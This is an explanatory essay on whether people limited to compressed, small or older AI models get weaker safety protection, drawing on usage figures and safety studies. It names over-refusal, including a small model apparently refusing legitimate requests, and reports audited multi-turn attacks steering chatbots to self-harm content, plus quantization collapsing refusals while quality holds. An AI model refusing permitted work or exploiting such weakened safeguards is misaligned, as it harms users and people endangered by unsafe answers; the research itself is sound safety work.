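# Unequal safety for users who can only run compressed or older AI models

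## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their most capable AI models, offer lighter ones for free, and publish others that anyone may download and run on a phone or computer. Which version someone uses depends partly on whether they can afford a subscription or a phone with enough memory. The claim of unequal safety is that poorer people, and people in poorer regions, therefore get systematically weaker protection against harmful answers, and that this is unfair. The difference in protection can be measured, but someone could accept the measurements and still not consider the difference unjust.

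### Two users and their safeguards

Suppose two people ask an AI model how many paracetamol tablets in a day are too many. One pays for a subscription and asks a company's most capable model, which runs on the company's servers. The other has an old phone and a poor connection, and asks a small compressed model stored on the phone. Google's AI Edge Gallery app, for example, can run Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, as what The Decoder calls a purely local model. Even this model is too big for many old phones. InfoQ (2026) says it needs 8GB of memory and 2GB of storage, and Google lists the file at 2.58GB. Someone whose phone has half that memory would probably have to use a smaller or older model.

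Both people may well get a correct answer, but they differ in how many safeguards protect them from a bad one. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance that an AI system's answer harms the user or someone else. Model-level safeguards are safe behaviour that the developer has trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. System-level safeguards are protections that whoever runs the model adds around it, such as filters, age checks and crisis messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, makes the same distinction. It separates methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training favours the ones they rate well, from tools that monitor and control the model while it is in use. It rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and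 misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. That extra demand matters on a cheap phone, where a second model that screens the first would compete with it for memory.

The subscriber has both model-level and system-level protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's safety tests, describes a system-level measure called "safety context", which brings together warning signs from separate conversations. If the subscriber wrote last night about wanting to die, that can change how the system handles today's question about tablets. The phone owner has only whatever model-level safeguards survived compression, unless the app's maker added others. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that those who build on these downloadable models will in some contexts need extra safeguards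 to replicate the system-level protections of its hosted products.

A finer division comes from Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. They place safety at three layers:

- The model, with the safety behaviour in its weights. Everything that anyone builds on the model inherits this layer.
- The developer system, which other companies' apps reach through an API (a technical interface). Here the vendor usually adds the least.
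- The consumer system, the vendor's own app or website, with its hidden instructions, filters, age checks and crisis lines.

Each layer can act on both the incoming question and the outgoing answer. Every one of these controls is optional, so a person's protection depends on which ones the companies involved have switched on. The subscriber's question passes through all three layers, while the phone owner's passes through only one. Someone using a cheap third-party app falls between these two users, with the weights, the vendor's thin developer layer, and whatever the app's maker has added.

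The outer layers vary widely in how much protection they add. Steel and colleagues ran 420 attacks in which an attacking model steered a conversation, turn by turn, towards harmful content such as encouragement of self-harm. In 145 of them, about 35%, the chatbot produced the content in full. Attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded in only 5% of runs, because a filter blocks such requests before the model can answer. Attacks on Gemini succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 67% in the app, so the app's outer layer added essentially no protection. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded less often in the app (38%) than through the API (62%), but the app used a different, usually smaller, model, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the filters.

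Attacks through the API succeeded in 2% of 60 runs on Claude Haiku, the small, cheap member of Anthropic's Claude family, so a small model is not necessarily unsafe. Users without the consumer layer are therefore not always badly protected; their protection depends on what the developer trained into the model. All these rates measure attacks by determined users who know how to pressure a model, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary questions get unsafe answers.

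### How models get smaller and users end up on old ones

Compression is any method that makes a trained model need less memory or computing power. Quantization stores each of the model's numbers, called parameters, with fewer bits. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 20.9 billion parameters, which would fill about 42GB at the usual 16 bits each. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits, which cut the file to about 13GB and lets the model run on a machine with 16GB of memory. Pruning removes parameters, or whole blocks of them, that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Tanner and Kerry (2025), in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?*, cite Microsoft's Phi models, distilled from GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also explain that small models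 appeal to low- and middle-income countries because bandwidth and computing power are scarce there.

A developer can also release a small model alongside its flagship. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a family of three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. In Google's Gemma 3n, the smaller model is nested inside the larger one, and developers can extract versions of intermediate size, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card*. How a model was made small matters for safety because it affects whether anyone has tested the result. A developer that releases a smaller model alongside its flagship can test it separately, as OpenAI does with Luna. When a volunteer quantizes a published model and uploads the copy, the original developer's test results may no longer apply to it.

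Poverty is only one of several reasons people end up on old models. With a hosted chatbot, the company decides which model each user gets. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 came out, only paying users got the flagship, and free users' regular chats stayed on the older default. Free users moved to Luna a few weeks later, on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Products that embed another company's chatbot can also lag. When ChatGPT's default changed in May 2026, it was unclear when the version built into Apple's devices would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026).

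Access to an older model can also be a paid benefit. NDTV reported that after that same change in May, paying subscribers kept access to the previous default for three more months, while everyone else moved to the new one. Some users grow attached to the model they know, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes their dismay when the company sets a date for retiring it. A company can retire a hosted model on a set date, but a model file on a phone keeps working unchanged until its owner replaces it, and the developer can't repair or withdraw it.

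### What "less safe" can mean

The paracetamol question shows why "less safe" needs to be divided into separate kinds of failure. If the person has said that the tablets are for someone else's drink, the danger is that the model complies with a harmful request. If the person has a bad toothache, the danger is that the model gives a wrong number. If the person has spent the last ten messages describing a hopeless week, even giving a correct number may be a failure, because the model should have noticed a crisis and responded to it.

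These failures hurt different people. When a model complies with a harmful request, it often hurts a third party, who may be rich or poor and may never have used a chatbot. Wrong advice and badly handled crises mainly hurt the user. A claim about unequal safety for users therefore depends more on these two failures than on refusal rates (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines), although refusal rates are by far the easiest to measure.

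Developers already test for these problems separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, has separate tests for disallowed content, health answers and factual errors, as well as simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Separate tests are useful because a model can do well on one and poorly on another. OpenAI trained both of its gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests, but that training doesn't give the smaller model as much medical knowledge as the larger one. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, OpenAI reports scores of 57.6 for the larger model and 42.5 for the smaller at their highest reasoning setting. On the hardest subset, the scores are 30.0 and 10.8.

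Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, can also harm users. The person with toothache who gets a lecture about overdoses but isn't told how much to take is worse off too, and may guess. A study that counted only unsafe answers would make a model that over-refuses look better, even though it is less useful. OpenAI notes that some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, the small model in its GPT-6 family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

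Over-caution may also affect users unequally. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared open-weight models (models whose trained numbers anyone may download) with copies from which the researchers had stripped the safety behaviour, and found that safety training reduced usefulness more for non-English users than for English users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why some groups suffer both kinds of error. It argues that automated safety systems judge messages by their wording, and so flag harmless speech in some dialects and miss harmful speech in languages with little training data. The paper finds this reliance on wording in five existing systems, but does not test whether a system that looked at behaviour would treat language communities more evenly. Either way, its advice that anyone who fixes one kind of error should measure the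 effect on the other seems right.

Steel and colleagues think competition tends to correct over-caution more than it corrects harm. Users leave a chatbot that refuses too much for one that does not, but a chatbot rarely loses a user it has harmed, and often nobody else hears of the harm. This argument is plausible for people who can switch, but weaker for someone whose phone runs only one or two models. The extra cost that non-English users still bear also suggests that competition has not reached everyone.

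### The argument in five premises

Written out, the claim is an argument with five premises:

1. Disadvantaged users get different models. People with low incomes, old devices or poor connections use small, compressed or outdated models more than other people do.
2. Those models are less safe. Given the same questions, they produce unsafe answers more often.
3. Language adds to the difference. Many of the same people write in languages in which safeguards work less well.
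4. The difference is unfair, and more than an ordinary difference between a cheap product and an expensive one.
5. Someone has a duty to close it, and that someone can be named.

Premises 1 and 2 produce a safety gap only in combination. Bad models on old phones don't contribute to the gap if rich and poor all use the same free app, and it doesn't matter who uses small models if those models are as safe as flagships. Language can create a gap even among people who all use the same model. The argument could therefore still hold if premise 1 or 2 failed, but it would then be about languages rather than compressed or old models.

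The step to premise 4 requires a moral argument that benchmark results cannot provide. Cheaper goods are often worse, and many people accept this as long as the goods meet some minimum standard. Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4 either. Developers, app makers, phone manufacturers and governments each control part of what reaches the user, and arguably none of them has much control over a file that someone downloaded two years ago.

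### A measure of the gap

The empirical premises can be put into one formula. For a group of users *g*, let

$$U(g) = \sum_{m} p(g,m) \times f(m)$$

where *p(g,m)* is the share of the group's use that goes to model *m*, and *f(m)* is the rate at which that model gives unsafe answers. *U(g)* is then the share of all the answers the group receives that are unsafe, and the safety gap is the difference between two groups' values of *U*. Premise 1 is about *p* and premise 2 is about *f*. Given what the McGill audit found, "model" should here mean the whole product as the user meets it: the same weights with a filter in front of them and without one should count as two entries.

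The following example uses invented numbers throughout.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Richer users' share of use | Poorer users' share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| Light | 3% | 35% | 75% |
| Local compressed | 10% | 5% | 20% |

For richer users, *U* is 0.60 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.75%. For poorer users, it is 0.05 × 2 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.20 × 10 = 4.35%. The gap is 1.6 percentage points, or 16 more unsafe answers per thousand.

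The 1.6-point gap has two sources. The light model's share of use is 40 points higher among poorer users than among richer users, and because it is 1 point worse than the flagship, this contributes 0.4 points. The local model's share is 15 points higher, and because it is 8 points worse than the flagship, this contributes 1.2 points. Three quarters of the gap therefore comes from the local model, which accounts for only a fifth of poorer users' use. If real numbers were at all similar, finding out how many people rely on local models, and how bad those models are, would matter more than refining the comparison between free and paid chatbots.

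Under the formula, the gap can also disappear or reverse. If the light model gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, less often than the flagship, and the local model did so 4% of the time, richer users would get 1.75% unsafe answers and poorer users 1.65%. The result for Claude Haiku is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The formula treats every unsafe answer as equally bad, so it is better to calculate it separately for harmful compliance, wrong advice and mishandled crises. It also leaves out over-refusal, which can be covered by a parallel version with the over-refusal rate in place of *f*. Finally, it assumes that both groups ask the same mix of questions. People who cannot afford a doctor may ask chatbots more medical questions, and harder ones, and would then get more unsafe answers even from an identical model.

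The function *f* may depend on language as well as on the model, so that *f(m)* becomes *f(m, l)*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data. Scarcity may not be the only cause, because *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, also found a gap in Spanish and French, which are not scarce in training data. One open model, Voxtral, gave harmful answers in up to 28% of cases in those languages, 15 points more than in English. In the McGill audit, however, attacks on one version of Gemini succeeded more often in English (77% of runs) than in French (47%).

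The values in the formula are hard to estimate. The shares *p* require surveys or usage records that link income or region to specific models. Developers' own tests are the obvious source for *f*, but they do not measure everyday failure. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations without system-level safeguards, on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. In the August update, Sol scored significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated self-harm conversations, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic. Such scores can help rank models but cannot simply be entered as *f*. There is often less evidence for open-weight models, which are the ones people run on their own phones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed developers'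 documentation and found sparse reporting on most technical safeguards.

Finally, the claim is that the gap is *systematic*, so a positive number in one comparison is not enough to support it. The gap has to follow income or region, so that *U* tends to rise as income falls. A high failure rate among users of local models would not show this by itself, because some of them are well-paid programmers who run a model at home for privacy. The gap also has to hold across models from several companies and persist over time. The audit's API results ranged from 2% to 62% depending on the vendor, so a group's choice of vendor could affect its safety more than its choice between free and paid. A study of ChatGPT in July 2026 would have compared paying users of Sol with free users on an older default, while the same study in late August would have compared Sol with Luna. Researchers would therefore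 need to repeat the measurement each time a company changes the models it serves.

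## Who uses small, compressed or old models

The first premise concerns *p* in the formula, the share of each group's use that goes to each model. People use a lesser model because they do not pay for a better one, their phone or computer is weak, or their connection is poor. Good published counts exist only for people who do not pay, and there are more than a billion of them.

### People who do not pay

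OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If every subscriber uses ChatGPT each week, roughly one weekly user in twelve pays and about 1.1 billion don't.

In February ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Faisal points out that the new total of paying users includes business plans, while the February figure did not. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports about 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them gives 59 million, so the number of paying users grew by about 70% rather than doubling, and their share of all users rose from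 6.6% to 8.3%. Over the same months the number of people who don't pay grew by about 260 million, or six for every new paying user.

These figures come from one company and leave out its rivals' users. ChatGPT passed a billion users in August, later than OpenAI had expected, and CTV News linked the delay to competition from those rivals.

The model a ChatGPT user gets depends on their plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) assign the small model, GPT-6 Luna, to the Free plan and to Go, the cheapest subscription. The more expensive plans got the larger GPT-6 Sol in October and GPT-6.2, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation, in late November. Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that Free and Go users do not get GPT-6.2 for now and that OpenAI has given no date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists Astra, the most capable model in the family, in ordinary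 chats for Pro, Business and Enterprise. Plus subscribers can use Astra only in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks and programming.

| ChatGPT plan, early December 2026 | Model in ordinary chats | Access to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-6 Luna | No |
| Go | GPT-6 Luna | No |
| Plus | GPT-6.2 | In Work and Codex only |
| Pro, Business, Enterprise | GPT-6.2 | Also in chats |

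Go users pay but get the same model as free users, so fewer than 100 million subscribers have a Sol model. The gap may be large, but OpenAI does not say how many subscribers are on Go. The total also includes business seats, which employers pay for, so the model a person uses is less closely tied to their own income. In October OpenAI began offering up to 30 free Business seats to life science laboratories, but only at US universities.

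Whether free users are on an old model or only a small one has changed several times this year. In August their default changed from an older model to GPT-5.6 Luna, which is from the same generation as the subscribers' Sol. GPT-6 reached the more expensive plans on 7 October and began to reach Free and Go a day later. Since 23 November the more expensive plans have been a version ahead again. The difference in size between free and paid models has been steadier than the difference in age since August.

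The move to Luna was an improvement for most free users, since it did much better than the older default on factual errors in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also removed the limit on free text chats and added a Think button, which gives Luna more time for a hard question. The Decoder accepted that the free tier had improved in absolute terms but objected that its users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. Both points are right, but the second matters more for a claim about inequality, because a free user's answers can get better every few months while the gap between them and a subscriber's stays the same or grows.

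People also bring more serious questions to the free plan than they used to. In October, OpenAI gave Free and Go users in the United States access to Finances, a feature that lets ChatGPT read a user's bank accounts and suggest ways to save.

### Who can afford to pay

Many people choose not to pay, and most of them are not poor. The case for treating non-payment as a matter of poverty rests on the price of a subscription relative to income. The cheapest plan with a Sol model, Plus, costs $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. In its 2025–26 classification, the World Bank counted a country as low-income if its national income was $1,135 per person or less. A year of Plus would take 21% of the average person's income at that level, compared with 1.7% at $13,935, where the high-income group began.

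OpenAI sells a cheaper subscription than Plus, called Go. It launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and later extended it to other countries. Users who can afford Go but not Plus still get Luna, even though they are paying for a subscription.

Some people can afford a subscription to a better model but have no way to pay for it. Many adults in poorer countries have no bank card, which online subscriptions usually require. In Vietnam, OpenAI began accepting the local mobile wallet MoMo on 21 October 2026, but only for subscriptions bought on its website. Such changes can widen access to better models even if prices stay the same.

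### Where the users live

Most of the poorest people use no AI at all. The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) estimated from web traffic that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in spring 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, put the share of people online in low-income countries at 23% that year. Together these figures imply that about one person in 600 in low-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with more than one in five in high-income countries. Web traffic may undercount people who only use the phone app, but hardly by enough to explain a gap this large.

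The claim of unequal safety mainly concerns people who can't afford a paid chatbot but have enough internet access to use a free one often. Many of them live in middle-income countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil, and others live in rich countries. People who never use a chatbot add nothing to *U*, because they get no unsafe answers from one. They may have a serious complaint about being left out, but it concerns access rather than safety.

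Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025, a much smaller divide than in the World Bank's figures. The two sources are compatible because the Global South includes large middle-income countries whose users far outnumber those in the poorest countries. Microsoft also counted use of any generative AI product, while the World Bank's figures cover only ChatGPT.

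Use of Claude follows income more closely. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude conversations with its share of the world's working-age population. The first share was 4.6 times the second in Singapore and a fifth of it in Nigeria. Across countries, 1% higher income per head went with about 0.7% more use.

ChatGPT's user base is shifting towards poorer countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study based on OpenAI's usage records, reported 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and especially fast growth in countries with incomes between $10,000 and $40,000 a head. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that the user base was still becoming more global. If most of the new users are on free plans, which seems likely given the prices, the number of people who can only use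 compressed or older models is growing fast.

These numbers also suggest a rough limit to the premise, at least for ChatGPT, because most users in rich countries are on the same free model as users in Lagos or Dhaka. High-income countries have about 1.4 billion people, and about 94% of them are online. If 24% of those used ChatGPT in spring 2025, that was about 315 million people. Even if all 100 million of today's subscribers lived in those countries, which is certainly false, they would make up less than a third of the users there. The real share must be lower, since ChatGPT has added about half a billion users since July 2025, some of them in rich countries.

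So the share of ChatGPT users on a better model can differ between rich and poor countries by at most about 30 percentage points, compared with the 55-point difference in flagship use in the invented example above. This limit counts people rather than answers, and subscribers probably ask more questions than free users, so the difference in use could be larger. It also compares whole countries, so it doesn't measure the difference between rich and poor people in the same city. Even in rich countries, the typical ChatGPT user is on the free plan. The premise therefore holds for ChatGPT only as a difference in proportions, not as a division in which rich people use one model and poor people another.

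### Weak phones

People with cheap phones mostly can't run even small models on them. To find how many bytes of memory a model's parameters take up, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight. A model with one billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs about half a gigabyte, plus the memory it uses during a conversation. Gemma 4 E2B, as noted earlier, needs a phone with 8GB of memory.

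Google offers Android Go, an edition of its operating system for low-cost phones with as little as 2GB of memory. Google said in 2022 that more than 250 million people used it. Gemma's file is larger than the entire memory of a 2GB phone, and the operating system already takes up much of that memory. A phone with 4GB might run a one-billion-parameter model slowly if its owner closed most other apps. Phones with more memory are unlikely to become cheaper soon. Counterpoint Research, which tracks the phone market, warned in December 2025 that rising memory costs were hitting the cheapest phones hardest.

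Built-in AI models first appeared on expensive phones for the same reason. Google's Gemini Nano launched in December 2023 on the Pixel 8 Pro. Apple Intelligence, released in October 2024, required an iPhone 15 Pro or newer and excluded the standard iPhone 15, which has 6GB of memory instead of 8GB. The Pixel 8 Pro and the iPhone 15 Pro each cost $999 at launch. Many people who use a compressed model every day therefore own expensive phones, and they may not know that such a model summarises their notifications.

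People who choose to download models tend to have good hardware. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, for example, needs 16GB of memory, which means a decent laptop. Hobbyists run such models for fun or privacy, and companies run them to save money or keep data on site. Both groups could usually use a hosted model instead.

The owner of a cheap phone can still open ChatGPT in a browser. A hosted model doesn't depend on the phone's memory, so a free user on a $60 phone gets the same Luna as a free user on a $1,000 one. A weak device mostly rules out the local model and leaves the hosted one, which is close to the opposite of what the premise assumes. The invented example gave poorer users the larger share of local use, but richer users may have the larger share.

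### Poor connections

People without a reliable internet connection have good reason to want a local model, because hosted models need a connection. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, a report by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, estimated that about 300 million people lived outside mobile broadband coverage. Another 3.1 billion lived within coverage but did not use mobile internet, and the GSMA lists handset prices and a lack of digital skills among the main reasons. Most of these people also lack a phone that can run a local model.

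Text chat is one of the online activities that use the least data, which helps people with slow or costly connections. If a question and its answer use 50 kilobytes, including the app's own traffic, the 2.58GB needed to download Gemma 4 E2B would cover more than 50,000 exchanges with a hosted chatbot, or 20 a day for seven years. The download would take nearly six hours at one megabit per second. Someone who pays for data by the megabyte would save money with a hosted model unless the local one came with the phone or a friend passed it on.

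Local models make the most sense where the connection often fails completely and someone else installs the model, for example on tablets for rural health workers. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools for local needs that can run on everyday devices such as phones. If governments and donors follow this recommendation, many more poor people will use small models in a few years. The report gives no count of users.

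Small models already reach some people with basic phones through services whose operators choose the model. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. In 2023 it introduced UlizaLlama, a Swahili model built on Meta's open-weight Llama, to help answer their questions. The women need neither a smartphone nor a subscription, so a survey of devices and subscriptions would miss some of the people who rely on small models. The model's size does not by itself leave these women badly protected, because Jacaranda also employs people who answer questions and follow up urgent cases.

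### What no public dataset shows

No public dataset combines the income, country and model version of the same users. OpenAI knows each account's plan, the model behind each answer and roughly where the user is, but its adoption figures combine the individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Publishing the share of messages that each model answers in each country would largely show which regions use smaller or older models, without requiring anyone's name or income.

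Users' income is harder to measure. Researchers often use a country's average income in place of the user's own, which is risky where few people use AI. A Claude user in Nigeria is probably much richer than the average Nigerian, and a Nigerian who pays for ChatGPT almost certainly is. Country averages could therefore make it look as if poor people use models that only richer people in their country can afford.

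Surveys can ask about income directly, but many respondents don't know which model they use. The Decoder observed that people tend to assume every version of ChatGPT is the same. Researchers would do better to ask respondents whether they pay, for which plan, and what device they use, and then work out the model from the company's release notes for that week.

Usage data are worst for local models, which answer questions without sending a record to any company. Download counts are a poor substitute because one programmer may download the same model ten times and automated systems may do so thousands of times, while copies passed between phones on memory cards aren't counted. The counts also don't show whether anyone still uses the file. Local models produced three quarters of the safety gap in the invented example, but there is no reliable estimate of how many poor people use them.

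## What compression does to safety behaviour

The second premise concerns *f*, the rate at which a model gives unsafe answers. A chat model that runs on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit copy of the model its developer tested. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that someone other than the developer often made the copy with a single command, and that people usually check only whether such copies are still capable. When researchers tested copies for safety, the refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points in the worst case, while many copies behaved much like their originals and a few refused more.

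### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each 16-bit weight with the nearest value from a much shorter list. In the simplest version the values are evenly spaced, and for *b* bits the spacing *s* depends on the largest weight in the group:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1} - 1}$$

Each weight *w* then becomes

$$s \times \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the spacing between values at 4 bits is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is then 3.4 steps from zero, which rounds to 3, so the weight becomes 0.30. At 8 bits the spacing is 0.7 / 127, or about 0.0055. The same weight is 61.7 steps from zero, which rounds to 62, so it becomes about 0.342. The error shrinks from 0.04 to less than 0.002. At 2 bits the only values left are −0.7, 0 and 0.7, and the weight becomes 0.

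The file stores the whole number (3 or 62) for each weight and one value of *s* for the group. A single large weight makes the spacing coarser for every weight in its group, so the software uses small groups, often of 64 or 128 weights. Storing a separate *s* for each group is one reason a "4-bit" file takes slightly more than 4 bits per weight.

The names GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ recur in the research. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers and phones. Its levels include Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are methods of choosing the rounded values, usually at 4 bits and mostly for graphics cards. Both begin by running sample text through the model. AWQ uses the text to find the weights that affect the output most, and rescales them so that they lose less in rounding. GPTQ rounds the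 weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. Several studies also use NF4, a 4-bit format whose sixteen values are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

### Why refusals might change when fluency survives

The first few words of a reply largely determine whether it is a refusal. Suppose a model responding to a harmful request gives the opening "I can't" a probability of 52% and "Here is" 48%. If the software always picks the likelier opening, the model refuses. If rounding error from compression shifts three percentage points from "I can't" to "Here is", the model answers instead, just as fluently. Most word choices in a harmless reply are not this close, so a quality score averaged over many replies hardly changes.

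Kaya's measurements fit this account. In a stress test of refusal, most replies from 8-bit copies of three models were worded differently from the originals', and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. But the changes went both ways, and the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. Close calls can explain why single answers flip, but the refusal rate will fall only if something makes most of the flips go in the same direction.

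Researchers have tested several candidates:

- **A general loss of ability.** If compression simply made models worse at everything, the copies that lost most fluency should change most. Kaya found no such pattern. One 4-bit format cost Qwen2.5-3B more fluency than any other and left its behaviour in the stress test unchanged, while milder formats made it more harmful.
- **Damage to a "refusal direction".** Earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found this direction almost intact in every compressed copy examined, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical. That held even for copies that had stopped refusing. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding did push the activity of two models along the direction, but it also did so in copies whose behaviour stayed the same.
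- **Larger errors in the parts that matter for safety.** Kadadekar identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and found that they absorb 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. The ratio was no higher in the dangerous copies than in the rest, so it cannot explain why some copies fail.

Kadadekar also measured how uncertain the models were about their first word and how far their confidence drifted, but neither measure distinguished dangerous copies from harmless ones.

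The sample text that AWQ and GPTQ rely on may also weaken refusals. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), for example, used 128 passages from Wikipedia, which is common practice. Such text contains few if any harmful requests, so it gives the method no basis for protecting the weights that produce refusals. Replacing the passages with medical questions changed the models' accuracy a great deal, but the paper did not measure the effect on refusals.

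### Refusals that fell while quality held

Kadadekar's study, from June 2026, reports the largest falls in safety. It covers six models from four families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They were tested in 51 combinations of model and format, made up of GGUF files at several compression levels, five AWQ files and six GPTQ files. People who compress a model tend to check the quality of its answers first, and if quality holds they may reduce or skip the safety tests. Kadadekar wanted to know how often they would miss a dangerous copy by doing this.

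Each combination answered the same quality and safety questions, and Kadadekar compared the results with those of the uncompressed model or, where that was missing, the least compressed version available. In nine cases, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while quality fell by less than two points or rose. The quality score in this table is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

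| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

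The nine include seven of the study's eleven AWQ and GPTQ files. Two others, both copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The GGUF files did much better. When an AI model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies, no file's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points in either direction at 4 to 8 bits, although one of the six 4-bit files failed Kadadekar's wider checks. By this measure, the largest change was 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 points at 2 bits. The table can show a fall of 13.6 points for a 3-bit file because it uses a separate measure of refusal. People who run a model on a phone are more likely to have a GGUF file than an AWQ or GPTQ one, so the worst results in the table probably apply to few of them.

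Llama 3.2 1B's quality scores rose by 8 points after compression, which is odd because a model that has lost information should not improve. Its answers may have changed in length or style in a way that raises this score. If so, the score did not reveal a visible change in the model, which would still be a reason not to rely on such scores.

The exact refusal rates depend heavily on the method used to measure them. For one file, Gemma's estimate differed by 65 points from that of a simple search for refusal phrases. The collapse appears with both methods, though, since Gemma's estimates also changed by more than 50 points for the worst AWQ and GPTQ files. When Claude Sonnet 4 classified 11,470 of the answers again, its labels matched Gemma's on 90% of them, and every dangerous case was still classified as dangerous.

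Kadadekar also proposes a screening index, the Refusal Template Stability Index. A model with intact safety training tends to open its refusals with the same stock phrases. In the dangerous copies the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. The index combines four measures of this drift:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each *φ* is the size of one change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four changes are in the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and the average length. The weights *w* reflect how closely each change tracked the fall in refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all nine dangerous cases and one borderline case for full safety testing, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed files. The best single measure caught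 nine of those ten cases. Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff on these same files, so the index may do worse on others. It also requires harmful test prompts and the original model's replies to them, so calculating it already involves much of the work of a safety test.

The study used only English prompts and single questions, with no filter in front of the model. It can't show how compression affects safety in languages with less training data, or in the much larger models that companies run on their own servers.

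### Comparison with random noise

A 4-bit copy of a model differs from the original by small errors. In November 2026, Kaya tested whether any errors of that size would disturb refusals in the same way, using three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

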